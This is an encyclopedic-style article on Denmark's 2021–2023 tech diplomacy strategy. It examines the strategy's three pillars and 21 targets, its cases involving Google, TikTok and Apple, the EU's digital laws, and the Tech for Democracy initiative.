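# Denmark's Strategy for Tech Diplomacy 2021–2023

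## What the strategy is and why Denmark wrote it

Denmark's Strategy for Tech Diplomacy 2021–2023 was the Danish foreign ministry's plan for dealing with large technology companies as a matter of foreign and security policy. The ministry published it in February 2021. It had three priorities (responsibility, democracy and security) and 21 numbered targets. For three years it set the agenda of Denmark's tech ambassador, who represents the government to the global technology industry. In 2024 the ministry replaced it with *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World*.

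Tech diplomacy, which Danish officials also call "TechPlomacy", treats technology and the companies that make it as a subject of foreign and security policy. Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen (later Engtoft Meldgaard) was tech ambassador throughout the strategy's three years. In *Updating diplomacy*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, she describes three waves of diplomacy. States first sent diplomats to one another, a practice she dates from the Congress of Vienna in 1815, though resident embassies are much older. After the Second World War, states also posted diplomats to international organisations in cities such as New York and Geneva. In the third wave, they deal with companies.

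### The first tech ambassador

Denmark created the post of ambassador to the technology industry before it wrote the strategy. In early 2017 Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the post at a Copenhagen conference on the future of diplomacy, as WGBH's *Denmark's foreign service will soon send an ambassador to the tech world* (2017) reported. The ministry's announcement, which the Diplomatic Portal reproduced, still used the title "digitisation ambassador". Samuelsen justified the post by saying that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*. In May 2017 the ministry gave the job to Casper Klynge, its ambassador to Indonesia. The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*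 (2017) reported that Samuelsen described the work as a broad dialogue with companies, research institutions, cities and other governments, partly to learn what was coming and partly to promote Danish interests and values.

*The TechPlomacy Approach*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, sets out the ministry's fuller case in three steps. First, technology drives some of the largest changes in society, from automation at work to the conduct of elections. Second, a few multinational companies drive the technology, and their economic and political power now matches or exceeds that of some states. Third, the technology and the companies together are changing relations between states, for example in the disputes over 5G mobile networks. A government that talks only to other governments will therefore miss much of what affects its citizens. Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard's *Diplomacy in the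 Digital Age* (2020) calls this gap a "diplomatic deficit".

Supporters of the strategy often compare tech companies with states in financial terms. HuffPost's *TechPlomacy*, an early Danish argument for the initiative, pointed to companies whose market value exceeded the GDP of most nations. This is a loose comparison, because market value is the price of all a company's shares, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. Companies also lack the legitimacy of states because nobody can vote them in or out, as Engtoft Larsen conceded in an interview that Hendrix published as *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (2023). Her better argument doesn't depend on comparing companies with states. Danes work, read the news and meet partners through products whose designers, on the American west coast, have no particular reason to think about Denmark, so somebody has to tell them what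 Danes care about. *TechPlomacy* had already acknowledged that Denmark and the companies would often disagree, and treated this as another reason to talk, as it is with foreign governments.

Klynge had found it hard to get the companies into meaningful discussion, and he left at the end of February 2020 for a job at Microsoft. That August the ministry named Engtoft Larsen as his successor. She was 33, came from the World Economic Forum and became the youngest ambassador in Danish history. Jeppe Kofod, by then foreign minister, used the occasion to call for "a new strategy and a relaunch of the tech initiative", as Wenande reported in *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* (2020). He wanted a more goal-oriented effort that would push the technology giants to behave as good citizens of the global community.

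Adam Fejerskov and Robin May Schott of the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) agreed that the first phase needed correcting. In *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, they judged its ambitions far too broad because it had tried to bring about change in areas that the Danish foreign service could not influence. They read the new strategy as a revival with a more critical tone, and linked that tone to a wider public loss of trust in the industry after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica affair, which involved the misuse of Facebook users' data, and the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

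### The 2021 document

The 2021 strategy was the first document Denmark devoted to tech diplomacy, as Leonov notes in *Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* (2026). The foreign ministry had previously set out its aims for tech diplomacy in its general foreign and security policy strategy for 2017–18. The exact day of publication is a little uncertain. In its press list, *TechPlomacy in the news*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador puts its own press release under 2 February 2021 but Danish newspaper reports of the launch under 10 February.

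*Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021), a summary by the digital policy tracker Digital Watch, reports that the ministry wanted technology to uphold democratic values and human rights and to help solve global problems, above all the climate crisis. The ministry asked companies to take responsibility in proportion to their size and impact, and it planned to work through the EU and NATO and with like-minded countries, companies and organisations. According to the launch statement, which Ruengchinda republished in *Denmark launches new strategy for 'TechPlomacy'*, the core idea was that the rights, laws and principles that people live by offline should also apply online.

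The clearest wording of the three pillars comes from Engtoft Larsen. In an article for a Danish foreign-policy journal, Engtoft Larsen's *Fælles om den digitale fremtid* (2021), she gave them as follows (in translation):

- The technology giants must live up to their responsibility to society and operate on fair terms.
- The global digital rules must start from democratic values and human rights.
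- Technology must support Denmark's security and safety.

She singled out the second as the core of a struggle over values. The third covers more than the English word "security" does. The Danish phrase pairs *sikkerhed*, security, with *tryghed*, the everyday sense of being safe, so the ministry could put cooperating with NATO and protecting children online under the same heading.

Rivalry between states is also a recurring theme of the strategy. Liebetrau, in *Danmark må vågne op og tage stilling til techudfordrerne* (2021), quotes its statement that technology is central to the great-power rivalry between the United States and China. He also quotes a passage in which the ministry describes investment in research and new technology as a decisive factor in geopolitical competition and says it is shifting existing balances of power. The ministry was therefore worried about both the power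 of companies over democratic societies and the place of a small country between two technological great powers. These concerns can conflict, because a government that wants to restrain American companies may also want their help in keeping its own alliance ahead.

The ministry could point to some public support for the first worry. Engtoft Larsen cites a 2020 report that the firm Analyse & Tal wrote for the ministry, in which only 3 percent of Danes thought companies should set the guidelines for new technology. Most preferred that international organisations set them. She announced a large annual opinion survey, meant to give citizens a more active part in foreign policy.

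### What kind of document it is

The strategy is a ministry's plan for its own work. It is not a law and does not bind companies, although the Danish news site Altinget headlined its report of the launch with the government's wish to clip the technology giants' wings. Fines and prohibitions need legislation from the Danish parliament or, for much of the digital market, from the EU. In 2021 the EU was still negotiating its two main laws on the subject, the Digital Services Act, on how platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the Digital Markets Act, on the market power of the largest platforms.

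Instead, the ministry used persuasion in two ways. Its diplomats took questions and complaints from Danish authorities directly to the companies, much as an embassy raises a consular case with a host government. They also tried to shape international rules through the EU, the UN and groups of allied countries. In the 2023 interview that Hendrix published, Engtoft Larsen said that companies have to obey the law, but that perfect regulation is not coming soon, and in the meantime Denmark tells them it expects more than the law requires.

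One reason a company worth more than Denmark's annual output might listen to Denmark is that the country has a vote in the EU, whose market no large company can afford to leave. But this means the power lies mainly with the EU. In a 2024 article that Nordot carried, the digital-policy expert Jovan Kurbalija argued that a single member state cannot negotiate AI rules with the companies because that is the EU's job. He made an exception for cybersecurity, where member states can still make their own laws. On this view, the ambassador's influence on Denmark's position in Brussels may matter more than anything she obtains in California.

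### The office and the missing council

The strategy gave the ambassador teams in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing and a global mandate, meaning that she was not accredited to any single country. *Introducing TechPlomacy*, a page from Klynge's time, already describes the same mandate and locations. Martin Rune Hoxer, who ran Denmark's innovation centre in Shanghai, told FST Government in 2021 that the Beijing staff worked inside the Danish embassy. By April 2023, Engtoft Larsen was describing her team as based in California and Copenhagen, and she mentioned Beijing only as one of about 20 embassies in a wider network that also included those in Kenya and India.

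According to *Team*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, the staff included career diplomats, technology experts, entrepreneurs, security professionals and students. Three other ministries (those for business, for research, and for climate and energy) also lent the office staff, according to its *Danish Government Partners*. This mattered because the questions the diplomats took to companies came largely from other parts of the Danish state. Sweden chose a narrower model, with an ambassador for cyber and digital affairs who sits in the foreign ministry's security department and, as Leonov points out, has no offices abroad. The size of the Danish ambassador's staff and budget is unclear, so it is hard to judge whether 21 targets were many or few for the office.

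The new organisational feature in 2021 was to be a tech council. According to Digital Watch's summary, the ministry would establish it to advise the ambassador and encourage her work. It is also unclear whether the council ever met or who might have sat on it. None of the 21 targets concerns it, and Engtoft Larsen did not mention it when she reviewed seven years of tech diplomacy for parliament's digital committee in February 2024 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, *Tech ambassadørens indledende bemærkninger*, 2024). She did refer to an expert group on the technology giants, but that is a different body. It grew out of a separate government proposal, published by the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, and its task was to advise the government as a whole.

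### The 21 targets

Foreign ministries seldom publish what they hope to get from others. Engtoft Larsen acknowledged this in her 2021 article, but argued that Denmark had to be open about its aims if companies, citizens, civil society and other governments were to support the results. The targets, which the ministry calls key performance indicators (KPIs), are the most concrete part of the strategy. The responsibility pillar has eight targets (numbers 1 to 8), the democracy pillar, which the ambassador called the core, has seven (9 to 15), and the security pillar has six (16 to 21).

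Some of the strategy's targets measure an activity, such as a meeting, and others measure an output, such as a report. A few measure an effect, which is a change in someone else's conduct. *Responsibility*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, is one of the web pages where the ministry later reported its results, and it has an example of each. Target 5 was to establish a dialogue with labour and employer organisations (activity). Target 7 was to publish and promote a catalogue of responsible Danish technology (output). Target 3 was to achieve concrete changes in conduct by major technology companies in at least five cases that Danish authorities had raised (effect).

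The difference matters because the ministry was assessing its own work. It can hold a meeting or print a catalogue whenever it likes, and an outsider can usually check that it did. But a company has to decide to change its own conduct, and its reason may be a new EU law, a lawsuit or bad press. Crediting the ambassador would require knowing what the company would have done without her. Four years after Klynge's appointment, Verdict similarly tried to connect the post with material benefits for Denmark and acknowledged that a causal link was hard to draw.

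Diplomatic contacts matter as well as effects. Diplomats spend much of their time building contacts they will need later, and one of Engtoft Larsen's lessons from the job is that access to a company's headquarters takes years to build and becomes useful when a government has a specific problem to solve. A ministry that promised only effects would also be promising things outside its control, which is the fault DIIS found in the first phase. But a count of meetings does not show which ones changed a company's policy and which led nowhere.

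The wording of the targets also makes them hard to assess. On the results pages, eight of the 21 begin with "contributed", and almost any effort can count as a contribution. Only six contain a figure. All are in the past tense, so a goal reads the same as a claim to have reached it. Target 14, on the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Democracy* page, is "Strengthened civil society's digital resilience in developing countries". That would be a large effect, but the target includes no measure of resilience and no specific country. The dates of the entries also matter. On the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Security* page, the entry for target 16 dates from September 2022, when the strategy had 15 months left to run, and the entry for target 18 dates from March 2024, after it had ended.

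## Responsibility: holding technology companies to account

In the responsibility pillar, the Danish foreign ministry demanded that large technology companies meet a "societal responsibility" in proportion to their size and influence, and that they compete with other businesses on equal terms. None of the pillar's eight targets defines that responsibility, so a company could not tell from them when it had done enough.

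In the 2023 interview that Hendrix published, Engtoft Larsen illustrated the idea with the example of Greenlandic. Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, has fewer than 60,000 inhabitants, and a company can earn far more from products in English or Spanish than in Greenlandic. She thought the large platforms should support the language anyway because it is part of a culture, and she explicitly linked this to the responsibility pillar. For much the same reason, she wanted platforms to have moderators who understand Danish.

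A company that leaves out a small language is normally within the law. Legal liability requires a rule, an authority that can decide whether somebody broke it, and a penalty. The Danish government, for example, planned to revise the fines for misleading offers and to make online platforms disclose how they rank what they display. A platform that breaks such a rule can end up in court, while one that turns down the tech ambassador risks some bad publicity and perhaps a less friendly reception the next time it wants something from Denmark.

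The demand for equal terms is closer to ordinary law. Martin Rune Hoxer, of the innovation centre in Shanghai, told FST Government that Denmark wanted free competition in sectors that technology giants might otherwise monopolise. But competition authorities handle competition cases, and the foreign ministry does not collect taxes. Diplomats with a complaint can find the person at the company who can deal with it, report home on the industry's plans, and supply arguments for Denmark's position on a new law, but they cannot order a company to hand over documents or withdraw a product.

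### Three cases of changed conduct

Target 3, the promise of changed conduct in at least five cases, is the best test of whether this amounts to accountability. In *KPI 3*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador describes three cases, involving Google, TikTok and Apple. There may well be others, since the office lists these as key achievements and diplomats have good reasons to keep some conversations with companies private, but the public can examine only these three.

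The diplomats worked with Google to establish Greenlandic and Faroese as standard languages in the Play Store, Android's app store. The ministry says this supports local creators and developers. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to Engtoft Larsen's idea of responsibility, since Google had little to gain commercially. The change to the product is also lasting.

Google had changed one product without adopting a general policy of serving small languages. In February 2023, KVF's *Faroese language is 'irrelevant' to Google* reported that Google was still rejecting adverts in Faroese because its search engine did not understand the language. Faroese advertisers had complained for years. Niels Uni Dam, who heads their umbrella body, said the refusals made it much harder for local businesses to compete with foreign ones.

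Google went further in June 2024, six months after the strategy ended, when it added Faroese to Google Translate. *Faroese Now on Google Translate* (University of the Faroe Islands, 2024) describes this as a collaboration between Google and the university's language technology centre. Polar Journal reported that the same update added Greenlandic. The update covered 110 new languages, which looks more like a worldwide programme than a response to Denmark. The earlier Play Store change may have had a similar background, and the ministry's short account does not make clear how much its diplomats contributed.

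The TikTok case concerned footage of a Danish football star's heart attack, almost certainly Christian Eriksen's cardiac arrest during Denmark's match against Finland in June 2021. According to the ministry, TikTok's recommendation algorithm was spreading the footage until the diplomats immediately put the company in contact with "Danish stakeholders" to limit it. One would expect accountability to involve a government objecting when a company's own system does harm, as happened here, but this objection concerned a single event. The ministry does not report any change in how TikTok handles footage of medical emergencies, or give figures for how much the clip's circulation fell.

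In the Apple case, the ministry says it "helped expedite" Apple's approval of CoronaPas for the App Store. Denmark had developed the app so that people could show proof of vaccination, a negative test or past infection. Getting it approved quickly was useful work for an embassy, but it isn't an example of holding a company to account, because nothing in the ministry's description suggests that Apple had done anything wrong.

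The case does show how much a government can depend on a company's permission, even to put a public health app on its own citizens' phones. Danish officials had already faced this problem in August 2020, when Google removed Ramasjang, a children's app from the Danish public broadcaster DR. Google judged that a liquorice pipe shown in the app broke its guidelines, although DR had editorial responsibility. If Danish diplomats had persuaded Google to change how it applies such guidelines to public broadcasters, they would have had a much stronger example for target 3.

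The evidence for the TikTok and Apple cases is the ministry's own account. Engtoft Larsen mentioned none of the three cases when she listed the results of tech diplomacy for parliament in February 2024. According to the text of her remarks from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, she spoke instead about the EU, NATO, the UN and Denmark's work on government policy. The speech was short and she had to choose, but the individual cases were apparently not what she most wanted parliament to remember.

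### The 2021 white paper

None of the three cases touches the way the companies make their money, which is the subject of target 1. There the ministry promised only to contribute to Danish policy, and its main example is a white paper that the ministries of business and culture issued in June 2021, four months after the strategy. In the Danish government's *Towards a better social contract with big tech* (2021), "big tech" means companies that have gained great social influence and a dominant market position through their platforms, with a business model based on collecting huge amounts of data. The government set out nine principles for the society it wanted, which in shortened form are:

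1. Big tech's business models must be subject to democratic rules.
2. Children must have a safe childhood, with a healthy balance between the digital and physical worlds.
3. Big tech must support democratic debate and not undermine it through echo chambers and polarisation.
4. Platforms must do more about illegal and harmful material that they carry.
5. Free media must support democratic debate, and everyone must receive fair payment for creative work.
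6. Workers must keep their rights on digital platforms.
7. Big tech must help finance the welfare state as other companies do.
8. Companies must compete fairly and openly, and online shopping must be safe.
9. Democratic governments must make the rules for big tech, rather than the reverse.

The seventh and eighth principles explain what "equal terms" means in practice. A company whose main assets are software and data can sell to Danes without a physical presence in Denmark and can place those assets in a low-tax country, which a Danish shop can't do. In a survey the government cites on competition, 70 percent of Danish companies that sell through digital platforms felt they had to be on a particular platform, and 66 percent found it hard to negotiate terms with the platforms. Between 2007 and 2020, the share of Danish online advertising money that went to Google, Facebook and LinkedIn rose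 from 19 to 64 percent.

Some of the principles are in tension with each other or with the government's other aims. The government wanted platforms to remove illegal material faster, but it also worried that they already removed too much legal material. Its evidence is also uneven. On children, it cites a study that found a small correlation between heavy screen use and severe dissatisfaction, then assumes that screen time lowers well-being. The correlation does not establish this, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones.

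The government acknowledged that it did not have all the answers and that much of the work had to happen at European level. It wanted to regulate the platforms' business models within the decade. The principles are therefore aims for future laws and do not legally bind companies. Payment for media, for example, was still far short of the aim. In her 2023 interview, Engtoft Larsen estimated that the large platforms paid European news outlets enough to fund perhaps one journalist per outlet per year.

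In the same interview, Courtney Radsch asked her about her progress with the companies on privacy and their business models. Engtoft Larsen thought some were beginning to accept that they could offer a good service while knowing less about each user. She credited this partly to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and noted that Apple had found that privacy appealed to customers. Both are plausible explanations that don't depend on diplomacy.

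### The request to platforms and the EU laws

Outsiders cannot tell how much the foreign ministry contributed to the white paper. In *KPI 1*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador also reports contributing to a task force that coordinates technology policy across ministries, a 2022 digitalisation strategy with 61 initiatives, and the government's media agreement of the same year. The agreement included a formal request to the leading platforms in Denmark for more transparency and better access for researchers.

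Researchers' access to data matters because the companies hold most of the evidence about their own effects. According to the white paper, neither users nor authorities knew why a platform showed some content more prominently than other content. Independent researchers with access to the data could check, for example, how often a recommendation system leads people to extremist groups. The public otherwise depends on leaks, and the white paper relied on an internal Facebook memo for the estimate that algorithmic recommendations accounted for 64 percent of approaches to such groups.

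The ministry does not report how the platforms answered the request, which they were free to refuse. The EU's Digital Services Act has since made part of the request law by requiring the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain serious risks. If a platform now opens its data to a Danish university, it is more likely because of the Act than because of the letter.

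Danish input to that act and to the Digital Markets Act is the main legislative result under target 2. The European Commission proposed both acts in December 2020, two months before the ministry published its strategy, so the strategy cannot have prompted them. Denmark could still influence the wording while the EU's member states and the European Parliament negotiated the acts, until 2022. In *KPI 2*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador says only that it contributed "insights and perspectives", and it does not identify a provision that Denmark added or changed. Even if Denmark did change one, that would be hard to prove, because 27 governments and the parliament negotiated the text.

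These laws nevertheless supply the enforcement powers that the pillar lacked. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act, and up to 10 percent under the Digital Markets Act, or more for repeated breaches. In target 2, the ministry promised to contribute to "mechanisms of action" for cases where companies fail to meet society's expectations. Most of the other entries concern partnerships and discussion forums, including the Tech for Democracy coalitions, where companies take part voluntarily. These may be worthwhile, but they provide no way to act against a company that declines to cooperate.

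The ministry's information work is easier to measure. Under target 6 it promised at least 10 reports or analyses a year on technology policy, and in *KPI 6*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador says it produced about 20 diplomatic cables and analyses annually. That is double the target, as the ministry points out, but cables, the reports that diplomatic missions send home, usually in confidence, are routine work for any embassy and may be much shorter than analyses. The ministry calls them "pivotal" to Danish digital policy, but outsiders can't read them to check.

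This may have been among the office's more valuable work. Few Danish civil servants can spend their days talking to technology companies in California, but someone drafting a Danish position on an EU law would want to know how those companies expect to respond. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador writes in *Updating diplomacy* that its reporting made other Danish ministries more aware of the security and foreign policy side of technology.

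### Criticism and investment

The diplomats who took complaints to the companies also had to bring business to Denmark. Under target 4, the ministry promised to contribute to 10 specific export opportunities and foreign investments in responsible technology. *KPI 4* names one investor, the American quantum computing company Atom Computing. Denmark's digitalisation minister met the company during a programme the diplomats arranged, and it has since opened its European offices in Copenhagen. The meeting may have helped, but the ministry does not say what persuaded the company.

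The remaining entries are about joint work with Danish trade officials, appearances at events in Texas and Paris, and speeches that used Danish companies as good examples. One of the companies listed, Klarna, is Swedish. The ministry does not say how many openings there were, so readers can't tell whether it reached its target of 10. Some may be commercially confidential, but publishing the total would not have revealed confidential details.

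The ministry denies that diplomatic and commercial interests conflict, describing them as "two sides of the same coin". This is partly right, because a country with a lively technology sector has more to talk about with the companies, and a contact made at an investment event may later help with a complaint. But the interests do conflict when a government wants a favour from a company that it also ought to criticise. Apple is a harder case in this respect than Atom Computing, with which Denmark had no known quarrel.

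Under target 7 the ministry published a catalogue of 19 Danish examples of responsible technology. They range from the national digital identity, MitID, which more than 99 percent of eligible people have, to Too Good To Go, an app for selling surplus food. *Pioneering Responsible Technology Development*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, also presents Apple's data centre at Viborg as a "notable example" of one using green energy. It runs on offshore wind power, and the plan was for its surplus heat to warm local homes. The government was featuring Apple in a brochure on responsibility while also pressing big tech on tax and market power, although the data centre may well be good environmental practice. Google and Meta also have large data centres in Denmark.

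No evidence has emerged that Denmark softened a complaint to protect an investment, but such evidence would be hard to find because complaints that are never made leave no record. Other countries have kept political and commercial roles further apart. In the article that Nordot carried, Jovan Kurbalija said that Japan focuses on commercial representation in Silicon Valley, which it leaves to a trade organisation, while Switzerland's office focuses on science and education. Denmark also has separate trade staff in California, but it gave its political ambassador a commercial target.

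Target 8, on raising Denmark's profile, was also more about promotion than accountability. In *KPI 8*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists media coverage on three continents and public appearances, including one at the SXSW festival with EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and US senator Amy Klobuchar. The office does not report whether the coverage or appearances changed anyone's views or actions.

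The ministry dropped target 5, a dialogue with Danish unions and employers about technology and the welfare state. *KPI 5*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, explains that the diplomats had become busier internationally and that the unions and employers had taken up the subject with other authorities. This explanation is reasonable, and the ministry deserves credit for admitting the failure. However, its list still calls the target "Established dialogue", so the headings alone may not show whether a target was met.

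### Whether the companies would listen

The most serious published objection to this approach came from Fejerskov and Schott, whose brief DIIS published on 14 October 2021, eight months into the strategy. Besides calling the first phase's ambitions too broad, they argued that the companies did not want diplomatic relations, and that Danish diplomats' lack of access to company leaders had badly damaged the whole effort.

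The DIIS brief argues that even with better access, talking to executives can achieve little on the issues that matter most, because the companies resist any change that threatens shareholders' profits. It cites Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020, after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. (Google maintained that she had resigned.) The brief also distinguishes between what Denmark has an interest in and what it can influence. Cyber regulation, for example, matters to Denmark, but according to the brief, a country of its size is unlikely to shape it.

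They wanted the ministry's single priority to be the inequalities that technology makes worse. Their examples include facial recognition that fails more often on people of colour, software that marks down women's job applications, and automated welfare systems that penalise poor parents. Denmark could work on these through its existing development programmes and its partnerships with UN organisations, some of which collect large amounts of data about vulnerable people. It could also fund research and investigative journalism on the harm. It should also stop combining political criticism with help for Danish exporters.

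One difficulty with this proposal is that inequality is an even larger problem than the ones Fejerskov and Schott thought too large for Denmark. They concede that it is a "monumental challenge" and suggest that the ministry could divide it into smaller parts and choose where to act. But the ministry could do the same with privacy or competition. Their stronger argument is that Denmark has money, staff and a reputation in development work, whereas in Silicon Valley it has to ask for meetings.

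Engtoft Larsen argued the opposite in *Updating diplomacy*, though she did not mention the brief. She wrote that gaining access takes time but is worth the effort when a specific problem arises. She had also found the industry interested in understanding governments' concerns, provided that diplomats have something to contribute. She warned against treating the companies as a single bloc, because their business models and cultures differ as much as countries do.

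The TikTok case supports her point. When footage of a man's collapse is spreading by the hour, a diplomat who knows whom to call may help in a way that a new law or a research grant does not. The case does not refute Fejerskov and Schott's claim about profits, because limiting one clip cost TikTok very little. To refute it, the ministry would need a case in which a company gave up something valuable at Denmark's request, and it has not published one.

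The government and Fejerskov and Schott were closer on evidence than on access. Fejerskov and Schott wanted Denmark to fund people to document the harm, partly because governments need that evidence to negotiate regulation. The government's 2022 request for researchers' access would have made this work easier. A diplomat with good data on how a platform treats Danish users would also have a better reason to ask for a meeting.

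## Democracy and security: rules, alliances and protection

The democracy pillar covered the rules that governments write together, for companies and for each other. According to the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, it aimed to promote global digital rules based on democratic values and human rights. This put the ministry in opposition to some governments as well as companies, because states that shut down the internet or spy on dissidents also help write international rules. Under the pillar's seven targets (9 to 15), Danish diplomats worked through the EU, groups of friendly countries, the UN and civil society.

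### An EU foreign policy on technology

Target 9 was to deliver concrete proposals for an EU foreign policy on technology. The EU already had a good deal of technology law, but its dealings with the rest of the world were less organised. In December 2021, staff of the EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager discussed the problem with the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. According to the minutes, the European Commission's *Meeting between Cabinet Vestager and ECFR* (2022), they thought cooperation with member states could improve. Each state handled international digital issues in its own way, and the Council of the EU, where the states' ministers meet, divided the subject among several working groups.

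Seven months later, the EU's foreign ministers agreed on a common approach in the *Council Conclusions on EU Digital Diplomacy* (Council of the European Union, 2022). Such conclusions are political instructions to the EU's diplomats and are not legally binding. In June 2023, the ministers approved a second set, which listed priority actions (IEU Monitoring, 2023).

In *KPI 9*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador claims that Denmark "spearheaded" the EU's digital diplomacy, that all 27 member states gave it unequivocal support, and that this led directly to the EU's office in Silicon Valley. The unanimous support is less remarkable than it sounds, because the Council adopts conclusions by consensus, but Denmark may have done much of the work of bringing the member states to agreement.

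The claim about the office is weaker. The EU's announcement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *EU opens new office in San Francisco to reinforce its digital diplomacy*, says the office resulted from a commitment the EU and the United States made at their 2021 summit, and calls it a core part of the July 2022 conclusions. If Denmark shaped the conclusions, it probably helped bring about the office, but the summit came a year earlier. Vestager's staff also said the Commission's work on an external digital strategy was already under way in December 2021.

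Denmark may have made an important contribution to something that the EU and the United States had also started, but these documents don't show that Denmark led it. The ministry's account of target 9 doesn't identify any of the proposals promised under it. The ministry could strengthen its case by publishing them.

### The retreat and the network of ambassadors

The Cyber and Tech Retreat is a yearly meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where governments' cyber and tech ambassadors meet each other, companies and academics. According to *KPI 10*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, Denmark has co-chaired it with Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology since 2019, two years before the strategy. Target 10 was to use the retreat to strengthen transatlantic dialogue on new technology and digital rules. The ministry does not report what the European and American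 participants agreed on, so it is hard to tell whether their dialogue became stronger.

The meeting has grown. In 2022 Denmark formalised a network of ambassadors from more than 20 countries, and the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now counts more than 30 countries at the retreat. Denmark still leads the network with Australia. Such a group is useful to a small country because a company may find it harder to put off 20 governments that share information than one Danish diplomat. The members also encourage other governments to make contact with the industry a core part of their foreign policy. However, the ministry does not name any company that changed a policy, or any rule that governments adopted, because of the network.

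The retreat also appears in the results for other targets. Target 18, in the security pillar, was to bring at least 20 like-minded countries together for high-level security talks with the industry. In *KPI 18*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists the retreat first and says cybersecurity became a significant subject there. Retreat participants' visits to social media companies appear again under target 21, on children. One meeting can serve several purposes, but anyone who adds up the results across targets will count it more than once.

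### European companies and human rights bodies

Target 11 was to open a dialogue with 10 responsible European technology companies, aimed at developing a European tech alliance. *KPI 11*, a two-sentence text from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, says the ministry "initiated dialogue" with leading European companies and then refers to the ministry's 2024 strategy. It does not say how many companies were involved, name them, or mention an alliance.

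For target 13, the diplomats worked in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of at least 38 governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Denmark has sat on its steering committee since 2021. In *KPI 13*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador says that a Danish study became the basis for the coalition's principles for aid donors on human rights in the digital age. The principles are a traceable result that other governments can use when deciding which digital projects to fund. But the target was to make proposals on the technology industry's role in protecting human rights, and the principles mainly concern how governments spend their own money.

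Target 15 was to help put responsible technology on the agenda of the UN Human Rights Council. *KPI 15*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, cites resolution 47/23, which the council adopted in 2021 and which the ministry says Denmark led. The council had already adopted a resolution on new digital technologies in 2019, so the subject was on its agenda before the strategy. Such resolutions do not bind companies, but they are modestly useful because they give diplomats and campaigners agreed language to quote in later negotiations.

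### Tech for Democracy

The ministry's largest project under the democracy pillar was Tech for Democracy, which brought governments, companies and civil society together on technology and human rights. The ministry launched it at a conference in Copenhagen in November 2021 and presented it as Denmark's main contribution to the first Summit for Democracy, which the United States held shortly afterwards. A "Year of Action" followed, in which the participants were to turn their intentions into practical work.

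The fullest account is *Tech for Democracy*, a study of the project's lessons by Fejerskov, Pejstrup and Tjalve, which the ministry published in May 2023. Adam Fejerskov had co-written the critical DIIS brief of 2021. He and his colleagues analysed the signatories' survey answers and internal documents and interviewed more than 30 people. They caution that the study is not a formal evaluation. Many interviewees had taken part in the project, and some had an interest in seeing it continue.

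At the conference the ministry presented the Copenhagen Pledge, a political commitment to make digital technology work for democracy and human rights. Signatories filled in a survey and ticked any of six commitments:

1. Apply democratic values and human rights when designing and using technology.
2. Share good practice and work together on solutions.
3. Develop digital public goods that support safe participation in democracy.
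4. Support technology that helps civil society guard against human rights abuses.
5. Improve civil society's digital skills and safety.
6. Use technology to narrow digital divides, especially for marginalised groups.

The study counts 202 signatories. It lists 98 civil society organisations, 65 companies and other private organisations, 33 national governments and 13 academic institutions. These add up to 209, perhaps because some signatories chose more than one category. Denmark and the United States each had 24 signatories, and Ghana had 14. Sharing good practice was the most popular commitment, chosen by 80 percent, while 58 percent chose digital public goods. Only three signatories explicitly pledged funding.

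According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, Engtoft Larsen told parliament in 2024 about "more than 200 partners", apparently meaning these signatories. Calling everyone who completed the survey a partner is an overstatement. Fejerskov and colleagues found little effort to monitor the signatories or hold them to their promises, and concluded that the pledge's impact was "yet to be seen".

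### What the coalitions produced

Ten "action coalitions" did most of the practical work. Each brought together organisations from different sectors to work on one problem. The table lists the main work that Fejerskov and colleagues describe.

| Coalition | Main work |
|---|---|
| Content Moderation for Women Human Rights Defenders | A report on online abuse and censorship, with advice to platforms |
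| The Will for the Web | A survey of more than 7,000 civil society organisations in over 100 countries |
| Trustworthy Information Online | Recommendations for governments and policymakers |
| Responsible Technology | A map of the companies behind technologies such as surveillance and social media, and their responsibilities |
| Tech Solutions to #Unmute Civil Society | Advocacy for online access to UN meetings |
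| Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse | A collection of good practice, and meetings on comparable data |
| National Human Rights Institutions as Digital Rights Watchdogs | An alliance of institutions from more than 20 countries, and a tool to help them define their role |
| Meaningful Transparency | No specific work described |
| Civic Engagement in AI Design | A draft guide to consulting affected communities |
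| Information Integrity in Elections | Meetings between national and international election groups |

Most of this work is research, advice and contact between organisations, though it can still be useful. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, led the coalition on women human rights defenders and interviewed its partners and staff from six places, including Ukraine, Kenya and Cambodia. The coalition recommended that companies hire moderators who understand local languages and cultures, much as Engtoft Larsen wanted moderators who understand Danish. It is unclear whether any platform did so.

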